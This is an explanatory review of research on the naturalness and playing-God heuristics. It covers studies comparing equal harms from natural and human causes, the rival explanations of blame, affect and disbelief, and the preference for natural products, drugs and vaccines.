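# Naturalness and playing-God heuristics in moral judgments of new technologies

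## What the two heuristics are and how they can be tested

People often judge a harm more leniently when nature caused it than when people did. They also condemn some technologies as unnatural, or as "playing God", even when told that the results are good. Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011) illustrate the first reaction in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?* They asked 185 people, mostly undergraduates, to compare a burn from a nearby lightning strike with an equally severe burn from a fallen power line. Of these, 86 preferred the lightning, 28 preferred the power line and 71 had no preference.

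The naturalness heuristic would predict such a preference. People who use it treat natural origin as a sign that something is safer or morally better, and human origin as a sign that it is less safe or morally worse. People who use the related playing-God heuristic condemn an act because it seems to take over a power that humans should not exercise. Calling either of these a heuristic assumes a theory about how people reach the judgment, and that theory could be wrong.

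### Answering an easier question

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that answers a hard question by answering an easier one. In his Nobel lecture, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2018) calls this attribute substitution. Someone trying to assess one property of a thing (the target attribute) instead assesses a related property that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute), then reports the result as the answer to the original question. For example, a person asked what share of long-distance relationships break up within a year may go by how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind. In Kahneman's view, people understand the original question but normally don't notice that they have answered a different one.

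Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky tested this with a sketch of an invented graduate student, Tom W., who was tidy, dull and fond of corny puns. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, made up of psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them, after learning that the sketch came from old personality tests of doubtful value. The experimenters had written Tom to resemble students in the smaller fields, so resemblance and field size were negatively correlated (−0.65). Anyone who gave the sketch as little weight as it deserved would have put the big fields near the top. The third group's likelihood rankings instead matched the first group's resemblance rankings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

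A moral judgment would rest on a heuristic if people replaced a question like whether an act is wrong with one that is easier to answer. The easier question might be how the act makes them feel. Sinnott-Armstrong, Young and Cushman hypothesised in 2010 that moral intuitions come from a rule of judging an act morally wrong if thinking about it makes you feel bad, as a *Glossary* of moral psychology roughly puts it. In the naturalness heuristic, the easier question would be whether humans made the thing or caused the event. In the playing-God heuristic, it would be whether somebody is doing what only God, nature or fate ought to do. In both cases, the judgment should follow the answer to the easier question even when the answer to the harder one is different.

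The comparison with Tom W. is limited because there is a statistical standard for ranking his likely fields, whereas people disagree about the standard for wrongness. Researchers can therefore show that a moral judgment follows an easier question much more easily than they can show that the judgment is mistaken as a result. There may also be no substitution at all. A person may have thought about cloning for years and concluded, as a considered principle, that humans should leave reproduction alone. Kahneman holds that people who notice a substitution either modify the intuitive answer or abandon it, which suggests one way to tell the difference. Someone with a considered principle would have no reason to do either.

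### Sunstein's proposal

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this idea to reproduction, sex and nature in a 2005 article on moral heuristics, with cloning as his main example. The ethicist Leon Kass had argued that there is wisdom in people's revulsion at human cloning, and had included "man playing God" in a long list of what repels them. Sunstein took no position on whether cloning is defensible, but he thought that phrase came closest to describing the mental process behind the revulsion. He proposed that "do not play God" is a general heuristic, though what counts as playing God varies between societies and over time. Its secular form is "do not tamper with nature", which he saw in objections to genetically modified food and in the complaint that certain sexual and reproductive practices are unnatural. For cloning, the heuristic becomes a narrower rule against tampering with the natural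 processes of human reproduction.

*Moral Heuristics and Risk* (Sunstein, 2010) repeats his general reason for expecting trouble from such rules. Moral heuristics begin as generalisations from problems that they suit, and most of the time they work well. They fail when people apply them outside that setting as universal principles. Lying is wrong, for instance, but probably not when the lie would save a life.

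In an essay for Nautilus, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggests that "do not tamper with nature" suits large, complicated systems, where interfering is usually risky because people can't foresee the effects. The rule may serve people well in everyday life but mislead them where scientists understand a system well enough to predict what will happen. Lombrozo doubts that most people's aversion to tampering closely matches how well scientists understand the system.

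Sunstein offered his account as a proposal and called the existing evidence on moral heuristics suggestive rather than definitive. He ran no experiments on playing God and relied on other people's findings about food, water and pesticides. He also granted that a crude rule might do better overall than case-by-case calculation, since people calculate badly and tend to favour themselves. Opposition to modified crops may have a different explanation, such as distrust of safety assessments that the industry paid for. Most people accept interference with nature to prevent tooth decay, so if they do follow a rule against tampering, they apply it selectively.

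### Three meanings of "natural"

Some of that selectivity may come from the word itself, which people use in at least three ways.

"Natural" can mean untouched by humans. In this sense, processing spring water makes it less natural, even if a chemist could find no difference afterward. The naturalness heuristic defined above concerns this meaning.

"Natural" can mean free of human interference, or it can mean normal for the species. Some babies are born with six fingers on one hand, which is unusual for humans but not the result of interference. A surgeon who removes the extra finger makes the hand less natural in the first sense and more natural in the second.

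"Natural" can also mean familiar. Lombrozo recounts in Nautilus that critics denounced the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in 1978, as playing God with human reproduction. More than eight million IVF babies have been born since. The procedure still takes place in a laboratory, but people have got used to it, and Sunstein used it as his example of how societies grow accustomed to tampering.

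The three meanings matter for interpreting experiments. Suppose participants condemn a new technique for giving children unusually sharp eyesight. The technique is human-made, its result lies outside the normal range for the species, and nobody has seen it before. Their disapproval alone doesn't show which of these features bothered them.

### Religion and dislike of risk

In *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, Waytz and Young (2019) describe what they believe are the first systematic experiments on the subject. In their first study, they told participants that playing God means taking on the role of a higher power to intervene in natural or human affairs. People apply the phrase widely. When participants in a later study were asked to recall playing God themselves, they wrote about giving birth, running a small business and deciding which garden bugs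 to kill. The two heuristics overlap but are not the same. In a pilot study, participants thought that airline executives who conspire to fix prices were playing God but not tampering with nature, and that drivers whose cars emit carbon monoxide were tampering with nature but not playing God.

None of those examples has much to do with religious doctrine, which doesn't consistently oppose intervention. Waytz and Young note that Lutheranism teaches believers to carry out God's will through their own actions, which could make some interventions a duty. Believers did tend to score higher on aversion to playing God in most of the studies, but differences in belief and religiosity generally did not explain why people with more of that aversion disapproved more of science and technology. Lombrozo cites two national surveys with more than 2,800 respondents. Of the 2 to 3 per cent who did not believe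 in God, between 35 and 49 per cent still agreed that humans should respect nature "because it was created by God". This is weak evidence, because that subgroup is well under a hundred people and the question combines respect for nature with a reason for it. Several items on the scale that measures the aversion also mention God, which makes it harder to separate the aversion from religion.

Dislike of risk is a more serious competing explanation. Waytz and Young tested it by giving 494 US residents short descriptions of two scientific procedures, an established one with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. A person who cared only about risk should prefer the new one. Participants rated it slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26 on a seven-point scale) and slightly more a case of playing God (3.36 against 3.09). These differences are small, and participants might reasonably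 have doubted that the new procedure was safer. A follow-up experiment with 903 people partly addresses that doubt. It repeated the comparison and added a second one, between an old and a new way of sentencing drug offenders. Participants rated the new sentencing practice more acceptable than the old one and no more a case of playing God. A general suspicion of anything new would have produced the same pattern in both domains.

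### Matched-outcome designs

The comparison of the two burns is an example of a matched-outcome design. The researcher varies only the cause or origin of an outcome and tells participants that the outcome is the same. If they still judge the two cases differently, the stated outcome can't explain the difference, and origin is the likely explanation. This inference is sound as long as participants believe the outcomes are the same and nothing else relevant changes with the origin, but neither condition can be assumed.

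Participants may not believe that the outcomes are equal. Rudski and colleagues also asked about a leg broken on a hike and a leg broken in a car accident, which they had matched for severity. Of the 185 participants, 117 called the car accident worse and only 24 chose the hike. The likely reason, which the researchers also raise, is that reports of fatal car accidents are common and reports of fatal hikes are rare. Someone who imagines a worse injury in the car accident is still responding to the outcome, but to an imagined one rather than the one described. Researchers can partly address this problem by collecting ratings of how bad and how dangerous each event seems, then checking whether the preference remains after controlling for those ratings.

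The other weakness would remain even if every participant believed the researcher completely, because a cause can carry real information about blame or future risk. If a power line falls, somebody may have neglected it, and other lines in the area may be in the same state. A complaint to the company might prevent another burn, whereas no complaint can prevent lightning. When Rudski and colleagues showed their ten pairs to another 91 people, those participants attributed more responsibility to a perpetrator in the human-made version of nine pairs. Human origin and blame therefore coincided in almost every pair, and ten pairs are too few to separate their effects with much confidence.

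How much this matters depends on what the researcher asks. Blame is irrelevant to how badly the burn hurts the victim, so an effect of origin on that judgment looks like a shortcut. But a careful person would consider blame when judging how outraged to be or who should pay. The question "Which would you prefer?" falls between these cases. Choices between two chemically identical products avoid the problem of blame, since nobody has been hurt, but they still depend on participants believing that the products are identical.

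Waytz and Young used a different kind of test, close to the method of the Tom W. study. One group of 82 people rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures involved playing God, and a separate group of 82 rated how morally acceptable the procedures were. The correlation was −0.50. That fits the idea of a heuristic, but it is much weaker than the 0.97 in the Tom W. study and leaves about three quarters of the variation in acceptability between procedures unexplained. The correlation also doesn't show which judgment comes first. Waytz and Young acknowledge that people may call something playing God to justify a condemnation they have already reached.

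### Omission bias

Omission bias gets confused with both heuristics. Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, define it as preferring harm that results from inaction to equal or lesser harm that results from action. In moral judgment, this means treating harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave people pairs of scenarios that held intentions, motives and consequences constant. Participants often rated the harmful omission as less immoral than the harmful act, and those who did tended to think that omissions don't cause outcomes.

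Omission bias concerns what a person did. A response to origin concerns where the harm came from, and there need not be any person in the story. The burns can be rearranged to show both at once, by adding a guide who wants a walker to get hurt:

| | Lightning | Fallen power line |
|---|---|---|
| The guide acts | Sends the walker onto a ridge in a storm | Sends the walker across the field where the line lies |
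| The guide does nothing | Watches the walker head for the ridge and gives no warning | Watches the walker head for the field and gives no warning |

Participants who judge the cases in the top row more harshly than those in the bottom row show omission bias, while participants who judge the cases in the right-hand column more harshly than those in the left are responding to origin.

In real decisions, the effect of naturalness is usually hard to separate from the effect of acting or not acting. Some parents will accept a larger risk to their child from a disease to avoid a smaller risk from a vaccine. This could reflect a preference for omissions over acts or for natural risks over human-made ones, since declining the vaccine is an omission and the disease is natural. Baron and Ritov also discuss a third explanation, suggested by Prentice and Koehler, that some apparent omission bias is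 really a bias toward whatever is normal. Doing nothing is often normal, and so is letting nature take its course. To isolate the effect of whether something is natural or human-made, an experimenter has to keep both the type of conduct and the customary option the same in every version of the story.

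## Equal harms from natural and human causes

### Ten pairs of harms

The lightning strike and the fallen power line were one of ten pairs in the survey by Rudski and colleagues. Each pair described the same harm with two different causes, one mostly natural and one mostly human-made, and participants read that the two versions were equally severe. They said which version seemed scarier, more dangerous, more likely, more unfair and worse, and which they would prefer if one happened to them. They answered on a five-point scale from the natural version to the human-made one. The table counts the participants on each side and leaves out those who chose the midpoint.

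| Harm | Natural cause | Human-made cause | Preferred natural / human-made | Found natural / human-made more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg | Hike | Car accident | 125 / 30 | 30 / 125 |
| Food poisoning | Organic restaurant | Fast food | 79 / 37 | 12 / 79 |
| Electrical burns | Lightning | Power line | 86 / 28 | 57 / 72 |
| Lung cancer | Genes | Smoking | 81 / 44 | 16 / 115 |
| Severe sunburn | Day at the beach | Tanning bed | 136 / 13 | 18 / 120 |
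| Severe rash | Poison ivy | Formaldehyde | 131 / 9 | 8 / 144 |
| Puncture wound | Dog bite | Stabbing | 114 / 26 | 25 / 129 |
| Evacuation of a town | Volcano | Power plant accident | 115 / 9 | 18 / 116 |
| Deaths of 30 elderly people | Heat wave | Carbon monoxide | 79 / 31 | 10 / 144 |
| Temporary paralysis | Dart frog | Nerve gas | 71 / 21 | 20 / 112 |

In all ten pairs, more people preferred the natural version than the human-made one. People also found the human-made version more dangerous in every pair except the burns, where the difference was not statistically significant. The human-made version seemed scarier in eight pairs and worse in seven.

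These totals could hide a minority who prefer human-made hazards, so Rudski and colleagues also tested each participant's answers across the ten pairs. Of the 185 people, 97 significantly preferred the natural versions, compared with about nine expected by chance, and nobody significantly preferred the human-made ones. The other 88 showed no clear pattern, although ten answers per person is limited evidence.

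Some of the pairs are poorly matched for reasons that have little to do with origin. A day at the beach is more fun than a tanning bed, and a hike is more fun than a drive. Rudski and colleagues argue that hazards are unlikely to bring up pleasant associations, which is true of volcanoes but less so of beaches. Differences in enjoyment can't explain the whole pattern, because participants preferred poison ivy to formaldehyde by almost as much as they preferred the beach to the tanning bed.

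The lung cancer and burn pairs are the most informative, because in both people preferred the version that frightened them more. More participants preferred genetic cancer to cancer from smoking (81 against 44), even though more found it scarier (122 against 17) and more called it worse (83 against 28). In the burn pair, more participants found the lightning scarier than the power line (127 against 27).

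Rudski and colleagues then checked whether fear, danger and badness together could account for the preference across all ten pairs. They estimated that a participant who found the two versions equally scary, dangerous and bad would still prefer the natural one, by 0.27 on a scale where zero means no preference. That is evidence that origin itself has an effect, but I would not rely on the exact figure, because a single survey answer is a noisy measure of fear, and controlling for it removes only part of fear's influence.

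### Wildlife, forests and tremors

Researchers have found the same tendency when the harm falls on the environment rather than on the person answering. Rudski and colleagues report that Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993), in *Stated willingness to pay for public goods*, found that people were more upset by environmental emergencies when humans had caused them. *Justice and the Natural World* describes a similar result with a newer questionnaire, in which participants found harmful events more upsetting and harder to justify when the cause was human.

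In *The judged seriousness of an environmental loss*, Brown, Peterson and colleagues (2005) asked participants to judge losses, such as a herd of elk or a large stand of trees, that had one of four causes: illegal behaviour, carelessness, economic and population growth, or a natural event. Participants judged the same loss most serious when it came from illegal behaviour or carelessness, slightly less serious when it came from growth, and much less serious when it came from a natural event. Brown, Nannini and colleagues (2002) had also found that people took human-caused losses more seriously. Most of their respondents judged consistently, and changing the mix of losses on the list made little difference, so the ratings were probably not just improvised.

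A large British survey puts numbers on the effect. In *Effect of linguistic framing and information provision on attitudes towards induced seismicity*, Evensen, Varley and colleagues (2022) asked 1,439 people how negative they would feel about a local earth tremor that they could feel but that did no damage. Each person rated the same tremor with four different causes, on a scale from 0 (not at all negative) to 10 (very negative). The averages were:

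- 5.08 for natural movements of the earth's plates
- 6.80 for deep geothermal operations, which draw heat from underground rock
- 7.05 for quarry blasting
- 7.55 for shale gas extraction, or fracking

The cause of the tremor had a large effect, accounting for about a quarter of the relevant variation in ratings (an eta-squared of 0.26). Excluding the natural tremor reduced the figure to 0.07, so people distinguished between industries, but the bigger gap was between industry and nature. That gap remained when the question described a minor tremor that nobody could feel, with averages of about 4 for a natural tremor and 6 for one from fracking. Wording mattered far less, and calling the event an "earthquake" instead of a "tremor" made no significant difference for natural movements or fracking.

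McComas, Lu and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern among 325 US adults in *Public perceptions and acceptance of induced earthquakes related to energy development*. Participants considered no earthquake acceptable, but rated human-induced ones significantly less acceptable than natural ones. Telling them that the technology supplied renewable energy or helped to limit climate change did not make induced earthquakes more acceptable to them.

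*Perceptions of ecological risk from natural hazards* (Axelrod, McDaniels and Slovic, 1999) reports a survey in which 68 people rated five natural hazards and 28 technological ones. On average, respondents thought the two groups posed a similar, moderate risk to the natural environment, but they saw natural hazards as far less avoidable. The survey was small and the hazards had different consequences, so it can't show how people would judge the same harm from natural and human causes. But it is evidence against a simple version of the naturalness heuristic, in which people assume a risk is low because its cause is natural.

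### The affect heuristic

One explanation is that human causes feel worse. People who use the affect heuristic judge the risks and benefits of something by how good or bad it feels. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) used this heuristic to explain the results of four experiments in *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards*. Participants judged the same outcome, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. Participants who received identical risk information about nuclear and solar power also judged nuclear power more negatively. Siegrist and Sütterlin concluded that people's existing feelings about a hazard affect how they interpret new information about it.

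Comparing nuclear and solar power helps to separate the effect of feelings from the effect of human origin, since reactors and solar panels are both manufactured. If people respond to their feelings about a technology, they should be less suspicious of a human-made one that has pleasant associations. Siegrist told Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, that solar power has almost no negative associations.

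Siegrist and Sütterlin also report that participants' feelings in the situation fully mediated the effect of the harm's cause on their evaluation of the outcome. Once the analysis accounted for those feelings, the cause had no further detectable effect. This fits the affect heuristic, but it also fits an explanation based on blame. Someone who thinks a shipping company was negligent will feel worse about the dead birds, and that feeling will then predict their judgment even though blame produced the feeling.

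The best-known experiment on the affect heuristic, by Finucane and colleagues (2000), tested a different prediction. If people judge a technology's risks and benefits from one overall feeling, telling them it is riskier should make it seem less beneficial, even when they learn nothing about its benefits. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the US and the UK. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale, read a passage about either the risks or the benefits, and rated both again.

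Passages describing high risk lowered the benefit ratings by 1.01 points, and passages describing low risk raised them by 0.74. Passages describing high benefits lowered the risk ratings by 0.62. Passages describing low benefits should have raised the risk ratings, but those ratings fell by 0.14. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may not feel much when they read about low benefits, or that they know useless technologies are seldom very dangerous.

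The overall correlation between the changes in risk and benefit was −0.87 in the US sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with −0.74 in the original. These correlations look so strong partly because the researchers calculated each from twelve group-level results rather than from individual answers. Efendic and colleagues also stress that neither the original nor their replication shows that feelings cause the pattern. People may just associate "risky" with bad things and "beneficial" with good ones. The replication supports one step of Siegrist and Sütterlin's explanation, but it did not test the effect of origin because none of the technologies came in both a natural and a human-made version.

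### Blame

Blame is the most obvious rival explanation, and there is good evidence that it contributes. The blog post *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013) describes seven studies by the social psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske. They found that people see intentional harm as larger than natural harm of the same size, and proposed that people exaggerate the damage to justify punishing whoever caused it.

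The ranking of the four causes in the study by Brown and colleagues partly supports this, because people judged losses from lawbreaking and carelessness the most serious. But they judged losses from economic and population growth almost as serious, although growth has no obvious culprit. Wrongdoing therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a broader sense of responsibility still could be, since participants may hold developers, governments or people in general responsible for growth.

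Rudski and colleagues also asked their second sample of 91 people how outraged each pair made them. The human-made version caused more outrage in seven of the ten pairs. Across the pairs, the preference for natural hazards correlated only weakly with the perpetrator's responsibility (0.17) and more strongly with outrage and the victim's own responsibility (0.42 each), but with ten pairs none of these correlations was statistically significant. Rudski and colleagues estimated that people would still prefer the natural hazard in a pair that was neutral on all three measures.

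The victim's responsibility offers another possible explanation for the results of the two most informative pairs. Of the 91 people, 86 thought that cancer from smoking was more the victim's own doing, and one thought this of genetic cancer. For the burns, 69 chose the power line, which the victim had stepped on, and six chose the lightning. Participants may have preferred the more frightening version because they would not have to blame themselves for it, rather than because it was natural.

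Blame also seems to affect what people are willing to do for victims. In *Donating to disaster victims*, Zagefka, Noor and colleagues varied the cause of a fictitious disaster and measured willingness to give money. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Donate to Help?*, people are less likely to donate when humans caused the disaster, for example when dams fail because corrupt officials had them built badly. Participants may give less because they think somebody else ought to pay. They would probably give more if they thought that human-caused disasters left victims worse off.

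### Preventability and expected recurrence

A harm can seem worse because it was preventable. Brown and colleagues suggest this explanation, saying that people often consider natural losses unavoidable and part of the natural scheme of things. The ratings that Axelrod and colleagues collected are consistent with it. But preventability and origin vary together in most of these comparisons, including the one between growth and natural events, so the results can't separate their effects. A better test would vary the two independently. It might compare two forest fires started by lightning, one that a crew could easily have put out and one that nobody could have stopped, and then make the same comparison for two fires that people started by accident.

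McComas and colleagues come closer to testing control over the cause. Participants in their experiment found induced earthquakes more acceptable when they believed that people like them had a voice in the decision to use the technology, and less acceptable when private companies benefited. Neither factor changes the physical harm from an earthquake. People who care about these factors are judging how others made a decision that affected them. That is a reasonable concern, and it doesn't arise with natural earthquakes because no one decides to cause them.

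The expectation of more tremors is harder to rule out. A tremor near a gas well may mean that more will follow, perhaps stronger ones, for as long as drilling continues. Respondents in the survey by Evensen and colleagues had some reason to think so, because the researchers had told them a year earlier about tremors of magnitude 2.1 and 2.9 at a British well, both far above the legal limit of 0.5. A high rating for a harmless tremor could therefore partly reflect worry about later ones.

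Judgments about the past are less open to this objection. In *The climate change beliefs fallacy*, Hoogendoorn, Sütterlin and Siegrist (2020) asked people about the hurricanes of 2017. Those who attributed climate change to human activity thought the hurricanes had worse consequences and caused more suffering than did those who attributed it to natural processes. Future hurricanes have no bearing on how much the victims of 2017 suffered. But the two groups probably differed in other ways that could explain the result, such as how much news coverage of the storms they followed and how worried they already were.

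### Disbelief in equal severity

Rudski and colleagues started their survey with the broken leg, hoping it would make "equally severe" easy to grasp, but they acknowledge that participants may have ignored the phrase. In Britain, Evensen and colleagues found that 59 per cent of respondents in 2019 and 68 per cent in 2020 thought fracking tremors were likely to cause surface damage, which the researchers consider very unlikely. Some of those people may well have doubted the words "no damage" in the later question.

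However, Evensen and colleagues found that how negatively people felt about a harmless tremor predicted their opposition to a looser limit on fracking tremors much better than whether they expected damage. The standardised coefficients were −0.31 against −0.08 in 2019 and −0.49 against −0.12 in 2020. The researchers conclude that people object mainly to the existence of the tremors rather than to their effects. That conclusion is a little strong, because anyone who doubted that the tremor was harmless would also have rated it more negatively.

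Researchers can avoid relying on participants' trust by showing them the outcome. Siegrist and Berthold (2024), in *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*, describe an experiment in which Campbell-Arvai (2019) showed people identical photographs of forests and told them that the forests had recovered from either a natural or a human disturbance. People judged the natural disturbance much less negatively. Participants were unlikely to doubt a result they could see, but they could still have imagined damage that a photograph wouldn't show, such as polluted soil.

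If Ames and Fiske are right, disbelief is not a fully separate explanation. Blame would lead people to see the human-caused harm as larger, so statistically controlling for perceived severity would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

### Familiarity and culture

People get used to hazards, and natural ones have been around longer. Siegrist told Horizons that fear of a technology often takes one or two generations to fade, and gave microwave ovens as an example. He also described radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, as a natural danger that many people ignore.

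Familiarity alone doesn't explain the survey results well. Rudski and colleagues found no significant relation between preferring the natural hazards and judging them more or less likely. Of their 185 participants, 137 thought a burn from a power line was more likely than one from lightning, and most of those with a preference still chose lightning. In the British survey, people rated a tremor from quarry blasting as slightly worse than one from deep geothermal work, although quarrying is a much older industry. However, the question described geothermal heat as renewable, which may have improved its rating.

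Culture may matter more. Siegrist and Berthold asked 531 people in Germany how strongly they agreed with statements expressing a Romantic view of nature, such as "What comes from nature cannot be bad in principle". Those who agreed more strongly saw greater risk in human-made hazards such as pesticides and artificial sweeteners (a correlation of 0.45). They also saw somewhat greater risk in natural hazards such as lightning and mountain falls (0.23), so their view of nature did not make natural dangers seem smaller. The two correlations are hard to compare because all four human-made hazards concerned food and none of the natural ones did.

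Siegrist and Berthold say that studies in Asian and African countries could show whether the pattern depends on Europe's Romantic tradition. Rudski and colleagues, whose sample was 93 per cent white American, suggest that people who regularly face disease and famine may have less reason to think well of nature.

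## Preference for the natural version of the same product

Choosing between two bottles of vitamins is a simpler test of the naturalness heuristic than judging a burn or an earthquake, because there is nobody to blame. Many people choose the natural version of a product over an artificial one, a tendency known as natural preference, which some researchers call the naturalness bias. It is harder to tell whether they expect the natural version to do them more good or value its naturalness for its own sake.

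### Chemically identical products

In 2004, the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues tried to separate these reasons in two studies with undergraduates and a representative sample of American adults. They asked whether people preferred the natural or the artificial version of various foods and medicines, then ruled out possible reasons for preferring the natural one. When told that the two foods were equally healthy, or the two medicines equally effective, the great majority of those who had preferred the natural version still did. A majority of that group still preferred it when told that the versions were chemically identical. The preference was stronger for foods than for medicines.

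Rozin's group distinguishes instrumental reasons from ideational ones. People with instrumental reasons prefer natural products for their effects, for example because they seem safer, healthier or kinder to the environment. People with ideational reasons think natural things are better in themselves, morally or aesthetically. Someone who cares only about effects has no reason to prefer whichever of two identical apples grew without human help. Because so many participants did prefer it, the researchers concluded that a substantial part of the preference is ideational.

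Rozin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature*, describe the 2004 result as showing that most Americans prefer natural products even to chemically identical artificial ones. The original finding was narrower because it concerned people who already preferred the natural version, and a majority of that group could be less than half of everyone.

### Why processing matters more than contents

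People seem to judge naturalness mainly by a product's history. In *The Meaning of "Natural"* (2005), Rozin asked American students and people from the Philadelphia jury pool to rate how natural various things were before and after changes such as freezing, mixing, domestication and genetic engineering. Ratings depended more on how humans had processed something than on what it contained. Inserting a gene from another species lowered naturalness the most. Domestication lowered it much less, although it greatly changes an animal's genes and appearance. Participants considered a cocker spaniel only modestly less natural than a wolf.

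Because those changes altered both the products' contents and their history, Rozin ran a follow-up at Philadelphia's main train station using products that ended up exactly as they had started. Ninety-seven people read about spring water that had its minerals taken out and put back, and about water that gained minerals and then lost them. Another 99 people read about tomato paste that went through the same steps with sugar. On a 100-point scale of naturalness, they rated the restored water about 30 points lower than the original and the restored tomato paste about 20 points lower.

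These drops are not necessarily mistakes, because the restored products are less natural if "natural" means untouched by humans. Acceptability ratings better indicate whether participants minded, and they fell by less, dropping 5.5 and 7.8 points for the two kinds of restored water and 14.5 and 16.1 points for the tomato paste.

Rozin also compared the restored products with ones that had gone through only the first step and still differed from the original. Participants rated the restored products slightly less natural, as expected if processing matters more than contents. But the difference met his threshold for significance in only two of four comparisons, and acceptability did not differ significantly in any.

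Rozin's explanation draws on contagion, the idea that even brief contact can leave a lasting trace that physical tests can't detect. A person who thinks this way would consider the restored water different from the original.

### Doubts that the products are identical

Li and Chapman raised a broader version of this problem in 2012. They found that most Americans don't believe researchers who say a natural product and an artificial one are identical, as Rozin and colleagues acknowledge. Most people in their US sample also thought natural foods were tastier, safer, healthier and better for the environment. If participants hold those beliefs and doubt the researcher, they could choose the natural vitamin for purely instrumental reasons.

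Later drug experiments give a rough idea of how much of the preference such doubts could explain. Ji, Lappas and colleagues (2023), in *The Naturalness Bias Influences Drug and Vaccine Decisions across Cultures*, asked people to imagine that they needed a drug, and described a natural and a synthetic drug with the same record: 20 years of studies, effective in 85 per cent of users, and serious side effects in 0.5 per cent. In one experiment, participants chose between the two. In another, each participant read about only one of the drugs and rated from 1 to 9 how safe it was and how likely they were to take it.

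| | United States | Canada | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the natural drug when offered both | 90.4% | Not tested | 85.5% |
| Likelihood of taking the natural / synthetic drug | 7.45 / 6.67 | 7.54 / 7.13 | 6.57 / 6.41 |
| Perceived safety of the natural / synthetic drug | 6.86 / 6.11 | 6.99 / 6.59 | 5.83 / 5.78 |

Americans thought the natural drug was safer even though both drugs had the same side-effect figures. In the researchers' analysis, perceived safety accounted for half of the gap in Americans' willingness to take the drugs (0.39 of 0.78 points), with a margin of error from about a fifth to almost nine tenths of the gap. For Canadians, it accounted for 0.32 of 0.41 points. These estimates would be too high if people rated the natural drug as safer just because they liked it, as the affect heuristic predicts. Doubts about the stated facts probably explain much of the preference,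 but these results don't show that they explain all of it.

Li and Chapman's objection weakens the case for ideational reasons more than the case for the naturalness heuristic. Someone who sees that two drugs have identical safety records and still thinks the natural one is safer is treating natural origin as a sign of safety, as the heuristic predicts.

The table also shows that the preference looks stronger in a forced choice than in ratings. About nine in ten people chose the natural drug when they had to pick one, but natural origin changed the ratings by less than a point, and in China the difference in willingness was not statistically significant. A forced choice counts a slight leaning the same as a strong conviction. Verasight's *Natural or synthetic* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults, included "no preference" as an option, and a quarter of respondents chose it. The natural drug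 was preferred by 58 per cent and the synthetic one by 17 per cent, although Verasight's summary doesn't establish that the two drugs were equally safe.

### When the natural drug is worse

Most people give up the natural drug when it has a clear disadvantage. Meier and Lappas (2016), in *The Influence of Safety, Efficacy, and Medical Condition Severity*, ran five studies with 1,223 participants. About 79 per cent chose a natural drug over an equally safe and effective synthetic one. Only about 20 per cent chose it when told it was less safe, and about the same share did when told it was less effective. For most participants, then, naturalness decided the choice only when the drugs were otherwise equal. The choices of the remaining fifth fit the ideational explanation better, though some of them may have doubted the information or read it carelessly.

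People also seem to use naturalness as a clue to what a drug will do. Rozin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Scott, Rozin and Small, which found that natural products were less popular for curing an illness than for preventing one, because people thought natural cures lacked potency. When the researchers described the natural products as riskier and more potent, the pattern reversed.

### Real choices and vaccines

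Those studies asked about imaginary situations. Meier and other colleagues then ran four experiments with real choices, which Dolan (2024), in *People overwhelmingly choose “natural” products, from chocolate to drugs*, describes:

- The researchers offered 174 students a drink that would supposedly improve their grip strength, and 84 per cent chose the natural version. Both drinks were water.
- They invited 52 students to test a blood-clotting drug through a finger prick. Of those who agreed, 73 per cent chose the natural drug. The researchers staged the procedure and gave nobody a drug.
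- They offered 98 students chocolate and warned that the cocoa might upset their stomachs. Of those who volunteered, 84 per cent chose natural cocoa.
- They offered 200 people on and around a university campus a free sticker, and 66 per cent took one with natural ink.

The preference therefore affects what people do as well as what they say. But these were also forced choices, and most of the participants were students. The people who took stickers also rated the natural ones as higher in quality, so even this trivial choice may have had an instrumental reason.

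The preference could do the most damage with vaccines. Ji and colleagues asked 359 Americans and 322 Chinese participants how likely they would be to take a vaccine against a harmful virus. Americans averaged 7.27 for a vaccine with more natural ingredients and 4.65 for one with more synthetic ingredients. The Chinese averages were 7.80 and 4.29. These gaps are several times larger than those for drugs. This may be partly because each participant rated both vaccines, which made the contrast obvious. The result also fits the finding that people prefer natural products more strongly for prevention than for cure.

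Chinese participants strongly preferred the natural version when they chose between drugs or compared vaccines, so Europe's Romantic tradition, which has been suggested as the source of admiration for nature, can't be the whole explanation. Ji and colleagues point out that traditional Chinese medicine also encourages people to value natural remedies.

They also cite earlier research in which people who preferred natural drugs had more negative attitudes to vaccines and were less likely to get a flu vaccine. This doesn't show that the preference keeps people from getting vaccinated, since distrust of medical science could cause both. In *The naturalness bias*, a review of this research, Meier, Dillard and Lappas (2026) identify beliefs about safety as one cause of the preference and scepticism about science as another possible one. They also think the preference may become more widespread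 in the current political climate, in the US and elsewhere.

### Belief in the benevolence of nature

These expectations about safety may come from a more general belief that nature is good to people. Rozin and colleagues measured this belief in 301 American adults with a 24-item questionnaire. Fourteen items were statements such as "Nature is wonderful". The other ten compared natural and artificial products or events with the same stated effects, and three of these came from the pairs of harms that Rudski and colleagues had used. On a scale from −3 to 3, with zero as the neutral point, the average score was 0.66, and 85 per cent of participants scored above zero. The average was 1.11 on a shorter scale made up of ten of the items.

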